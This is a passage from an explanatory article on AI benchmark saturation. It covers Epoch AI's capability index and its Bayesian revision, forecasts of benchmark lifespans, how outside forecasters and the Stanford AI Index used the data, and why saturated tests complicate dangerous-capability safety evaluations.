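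Growth has stayed close to that line, which predicted a best score of about 166 for mid-September 2026, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month.

If the slope stays fixed and models improve by 15 points a year instead of 8, a benchmark's lifespan falls by 47%. With ARC-AGI's slope, models must improve by 21 points to go from scoring 10% to scoring 90%, which takes 2.6 years at the old rate and 1.4 at the new one. To restore the 2.6-year lifespan, the designers would have to make the benchmark about 18 points harder, and the best model at launch would then score around 0.2%.

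### Can one number describe a model?

Two models with the same ECI can have different strengths. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Burnham found a similar pattern in almost the same data, where most of the variation was explained by general capability and a second factor he called "Claudiness", meaning good coding with poor vision and mathematics. More recently, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI and the mathematics benchmarks but not software engineering.

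Epoch replies that one number still predicts most scores well. The formula explains an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Epoch now also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The objection still matters for benchmark lifespans, because a benchmark in an area that AI companies prioritize will saturate sooner than general growth suggests.

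The formula also weights every benchmark equally, whatever its content. Epoch points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. Using results on individual questions would avoid this, but only averages are available for many benchmarks.

### New benchmarks and the Bayesian revision

Epoch AI thinks its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high. Most models score near zero on these tests, where the curve relating capability to score is almost flat, so the data are compatible with a wide range of difficulties. Any lifespan calculated from these estimates would be too long, and the error would shrink only once models started to score well, when the forecast would be less useful.

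In November 2026, Epoch changed how it calculates the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the change as a move to a Bayesian model that gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and allows direct comparisons between models. The new method keeps the S-shaped formula but estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, instead of a single best value. A model's published score is the average of the plausible values for its capability, and the interval shown beside it contains 90% of them.

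In the new version, Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, assuming that the noise is greatest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards both ends of the scale. Epoch now sets the unit by constraining the average difficulty and average slope during fitting, rather than by using WinoGrande. It then rescales the results to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

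Epoch AI also changed how saturated benchmarks count toward a model's entry into the index. A model used to need four benchmark scores of any size. According to Epoch AI, it now needs at least four between 10% and 90%, after the corrections for guessing and errors. A model tested only on benchmarks that are far too easy or far too hard for it no longer gets a score.

### Are the units real?

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a deeper objection, that the distances on the scale come from the choice of curve. Epoch's formula treats a rise from 90% to 95% as equal to one from 50% to 68%, on every benchmark. This corrects the equal weighting in the GPT-5 comparison, but nothing in the scores shows that it is the right correction. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would show only the order of the models, not how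 far apart they are. The objection also applies to the Bayesian version, which keeps the same curve.

Lewis accepts that swapping one common curve for another would barely change the overall results, and is more concerned that the benchmarks have changed. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Adding them may have given those skills more weight in the index and made progress look faster. Consistent with this, Lewis finds that slopes are about 1.5 times as steep for benchmarks from 2024 onwards as for earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values.

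Epoch AI says that the index is linear in theory, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. It also says that a change in the index's growth rate indicates faster or slower progress. It can also cite METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, which accelerated too. Lewis replies that all three measures may share the same flaw. In the mathematics index, MATH Level 5 is the only test from before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than the newer tests' slopes. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single test with a shallow slope.

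Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", and WeirdML fits Epoch's explanation about equally well. The best test would be to give models from 2023 to 2026 the same questions, with all scores well away from both ends of the scale. Few benchmarks last long enough for that, and Epoch AI names this shortage as the main limit on its analysis. It also warns that the measures that sped up are mostly in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, so other abilities may not have improved as much.

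The estimate of a benchmark's lifespan depends much less on the choice of units. Doubling the size of the unit halves the growth rate and doubles the slope, so their product and the number of years stay the same. Lewis's argument makes it uncertain whether any shortening comes from faster progress or narrower tests. If both measured changes are real, their effects multiply, and a benchmark that once took 2.6 years to go from 10% to 90% would be replaced by one that takes about 11 months.

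## How forecasters, the AI Index and safety evaluators used the findings

Before Epoch AI had a capability index, it tried to predict benchmark scores from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Compute grows fairly steadily, so if scores followed it closely, researchers could estimate on the day a benchmark came out how long it would take to saturate.

### Predicting scores from compute

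David Owen of Epoch tested this idea in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using eleven model architectures whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Owen extrapolated from models with less compute to models with about ten times as much. The predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI cites Owen's finding that prediction is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve, and designers now try to start their benchmarks in that early part.

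Epoch AI later found that most models trained with less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of compute) did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 they rose by about 17 points, but the scores varied much more around the trend.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. These two figures give a rough estimate, which is an illustration and not an Epoch forecast, of how long GPQA Diamond scores should have taken to rise from GPT-4's 31% to 85%:

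(85 − 31) / 12 = 4.5 tenfold increases in compute

4.5 / log<sub>10</sub>(5) = 6.4 years

Epoch AI's 90% interval for yearly growth is 4 to 6 times, which gives an answer of 5.8 to 7.5 years. Models actually took just over two years, from June 2023 to July 2025.

The trend is just as inaccurate for the models at either end of that period. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and Grok 4 about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 24 times as much. At 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, Grok 4 should have scored about 48%, but it scored 87%.

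Better training methods explain part of the gap. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 42% on GPQA Diamond with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, while GPT-4 scored 33% in the same tests. On MATH Level 5, Llama 3-70B scored 22% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 58%, although they used almost the same compute and came out five months apart.

Reasoning models account for another part, because they do much of their computation while answering, which isn't included in training compute. Epoch AI also had to leave o1 and many other top models out of the trend because it had no compute estimates for them.

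The Rosetta Stone paper puts a number on the better methods. Epoch AI uses the formula

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, Epoch compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

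Multiplying this factor of 6 by the fivefold yearly growth in compute gives a 30-fold yearly increase, which cuts the GPQA estimate from 6.4 years to about three. That is much closer to what happened, but it is weak support for the method because the plausible values for the factor of 6 range from 1 to 50 across the three Llama generations. The calculation may also count some progress twice, since the 12-point trend already compares models of different ages.

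### A forecast for October 2028

A capability scale let Epoch AI extend the trend in capability directly, without using compute. The Rosetta Stone paper extrapolated growth of 0.55 units a year for three years, to a frontier capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. That rise is about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch then converted this into METR's time horizon. It fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the other 40%. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone. The resulting forecast puts the time horizon at 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

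The 17 weeks is hard to reproduce from the published formula, which is

time horizon = e<sup>3.69C − 4.58</sup>.

If the result is in minutes, GPT-5 has a plausible horizon of three hours and a model with a capability of 4.4 has one of about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. The forecast also extrapolates the line a long way, since the best models at the time had horizons of a few hours.

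The paper's main text gives a doubling time of around 5 months for the horizon, but the calculation in its footnote comes to about 4. Over three years, a 5-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 150 and a 4-month doubling time by about 500. METR's latest estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), is about 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by about 1,000 over the same period.

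The capability part of the forecast has held up so far. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 16 index points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier. That gain is about 0.67 of the paper's units, compared with the 0.60 the forecast implied. A forecast made in September 2024 would have done slightly worse. Epoch AI found that extending the trend from then would have underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of reasoning models. Epoch deliberately chose a date close to the worst case.

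### How outside forecasters did

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest in 2021 that included MATH and MMLU. Forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Steinhardt published the comparison in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). Epoch later tracked both tests, but it did not yet exist when the forecasters made their predictions.

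The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error over a longer period. In its 2022 tournament, it asked participants to forecast mid-2025 scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. It scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Experts had put the probability of the actual results at about 21%, 25% and 44%, respectively. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had put it at 9%, 7% and 20%. Neither group could have used Epoch's Benchmarking Hub, which opened two years later.

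In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford compared the new model with existing trends, using Epoch's runs of GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified along with METR's time horizon. He concluded that GPT-5 matched the trends almost exactly. This kind of prediction is much easier than the 2021 and 2022 ones because it covers a short period and starts from recent data. There was also little room left for a surprise on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5 scored about the same as the best Gemini and Grok models.

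AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey of predictions for 2025 that included results on Epoch's own benchmark, FrontierMath. Predicting these results depended heavily on which score respondents started from, because OpenAI had announced roughly 25% for o3, far above the 2% Epoch had measured for earlier models.

Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most but still predicted only 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. Models passed that score a year early and reached 94% by September. Repairs to the benchmark probably explain some of the gap between 32% and 94%, but not all of it, because the best score had already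 passed 40% before the repairs.

The large forecasting errors on MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath all went in the same direction, which supports Ho and Denain's argument that people underestimated progress when they designed benchmarks. But these errors are less independent than they look, because the forecasts overlap in time and a single advance, such as reasoning models, can make many of them wrong at once.

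### What the AI Index took from Epoch

The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The 2024 AI Index reported that models had saturated established tests such as ImageNet, for image recognition, and SuperGLUE, for language. It also reported that a system based on GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH in 2023. That was less than a point below the 85% threshold, more than a year before o1, so MATH's unusually long lifespan depends partly on where the threshold is set.

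The 2025 AI Index reported how much the best scores on three benchmarks from 2023 had risen within about a year: 18.8 points on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, 48.9 points on GPQA, and 67.3 points on SWE-bench. It also cited FrontierMath, where models solved only 2% of the problems, as an example of the harder tests replacing these benchmarks.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that tests meant to be challenging for years are now "saturated in months". Its main example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,700 expert-level questions on which the best score rose by 30 points in a year, to 38.3%. This is rapid progress but not saturation, and Epoch AI has since listed a best score of only 55%. Later in the chapter, the authors write that harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years", which fits the lifespans of the five benchmarks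 better than "saturated in months" does.

Two charts in the 2026 chapter credit Epoch as their source. One shows GPQA Diamond, where the best score reached 93% in 2025, and the other shows the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where it reached 31.3%. A footnote also cites Epoch's data for OSWorld, a test of using a computer's desktop and applications, on which the best model scored 66.3%. The chapter describes FrontierMath as designed to stay difficult, but Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% on the corrected version of its hardest tier.

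Stanford HAI credits o3 with 87.7% on GPQA Diamond in late 2024, whereas the first score above 85% in Epoch's own tests came from Grok 4 in July 2025. Counting o3's score would shorten the time to 85% from 20 months to 13, but OpenAI announced that score months before it released the model.

In the chapter, Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose to "close to 100%" in 2025, but its leaderboard chart shows the best model at 76.8% in February 2026. The higher figure accompanies a chart that expresses scores as a percentage of human performance, so it doesn't mean that models had solved nearly every task.

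The chapter also gives an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's score of 92%. The chart's label is "Precision@50", which normally means the share of 50 suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. On that reading, reviewers confirmed 21 bad questions, or about 2% of the test. That is close to the error rate Cobbe and colleagues estimated when they published GSM8K.

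The AI Index has used Epoch's data on training compute for longer than it has used Epoch's benchmark scores. The 2024 and 2025 editions used the compute data in their research and development chapters to chart notable models and the compute used to train them. Those charts cover the inputs to AI systems and provide no evidence about benchmark saturation. The 2024 edition could not have used Epoch's Benchmarking Hub, which opened about seven months after that edition came out.

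### The dispute over safety testing

AI companies partly justify releasing a model by showing that it lacks certain dangerous abilities, so they need tests that the model fails. If a model scores 20% on a good test of hacking skills, evaluators have evidence that its skills are limited, but if it scores 95%, they know only that its limit is beyond what the test can measure.

Some safety evaluators argue that they are running out of tests the best models fail. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of the tasks in METR's time-horizon suite. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the 95% interval reached 60 hours because the suite had too few tasks beyond the model's ability. Opus 4.6 had also saturated the tests relevant to whether it could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, so the company relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers,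 who said it could not.

Harder tests take time and money. If two experts each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, the evaluator must pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work just to measure human performance. On Epoch AI's podcast, Anson Ho also worried that a benchmark that takes six months to build may be saturated by the time it is finished.

Even a difficult test may not show the limit of a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) warns that tests before release don't establish this limit if the model can improve through repeated attempts afterwards. Epoch checks for such improvement with EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays a long, strategic board game. So far, models have improved little or not at all with practice. A model might also succeed at a task if it could use much more computing power, and researchers don't yet know how much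 this would help.

Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski were more optimistic on the podcast. Burnham argued that a saturated benchmark is still useful, even if models reach 100% on the day it comes out, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a clear account of what they can do. He expects benchmarks to survive as long as people can find tasks that AI fails. If someone spends half a day trying to get a system to do something they want and fails, he said, that task can be made into a benchmark.

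Adamczewski replied to the concern about cost that testing becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, and that a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggested comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue, which is also growing. To save time, more engineers can work in parallel, and AI can help with the programming. Adamczewski guessed that AI doubled his speed, though he stressed that people are bad at estimating this.

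These replies are convincing about benchmarks in general but only partly answer the safety evaluators. A saturated test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a safety case has to show that dangerous abilities are missing. Finding a task that AI fails isn't enough unless the task is closely related to the danger in question, because a model that can't assemble furniture from a photograph may still be able to break into a computer network.

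When models saturate a safety test, evaluators can no longer use it to show that a model's abilities are limited, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Real work is messier than most tests, and a model that passes a test of a dangerous skill may still fail in practice. Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected AI to have much larger effects on society by the time it scored 50% on GPQA.

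### What Burnham would give up

In May 2026, Epoch AI's Burnham proposed that designers could make reasoning benchmarks last longer by giving up at least one of their traditional features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, or a level of difficulty that experts can manage but AI can't.

Adding images is the easiest option. Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, then asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. People in an informal trial took well under half an hour.

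Designers can also make tasks longer, for example by having a model play many rounds of a card game such as Magic: The Gathering and learn from them. Length alone offers limited protection against saturation. Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a large amount of text, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

Another option is to use tasks that software cannot grade. Burnham cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a model, because the official judges marked AI proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs. He suggests that AI systems could also compete for a best-paper award or submit an article to a law review.

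Finally, a benchmark can include tasks that go beyond what any human has achieved. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved mathematical questions whose answers a program can check. Optimisation tasks, such as making software run faster, are another example.

Longer tasks and human grading look more useful for safety testing than superhuman problems. Many of the abilities that worry evaluators, such as hacking, are ones that skilled people already have, so a model could be dangerous even if it couldn't solve any open problem in mathematics. But human grading is slow. On the podcast, Burnham called this an acceptable drawback, though he conceded that evaluators could no longer run the test on a new model as soon as it appeared. A company deciding whether to release a model would have to wait for the graders or decide without the results.
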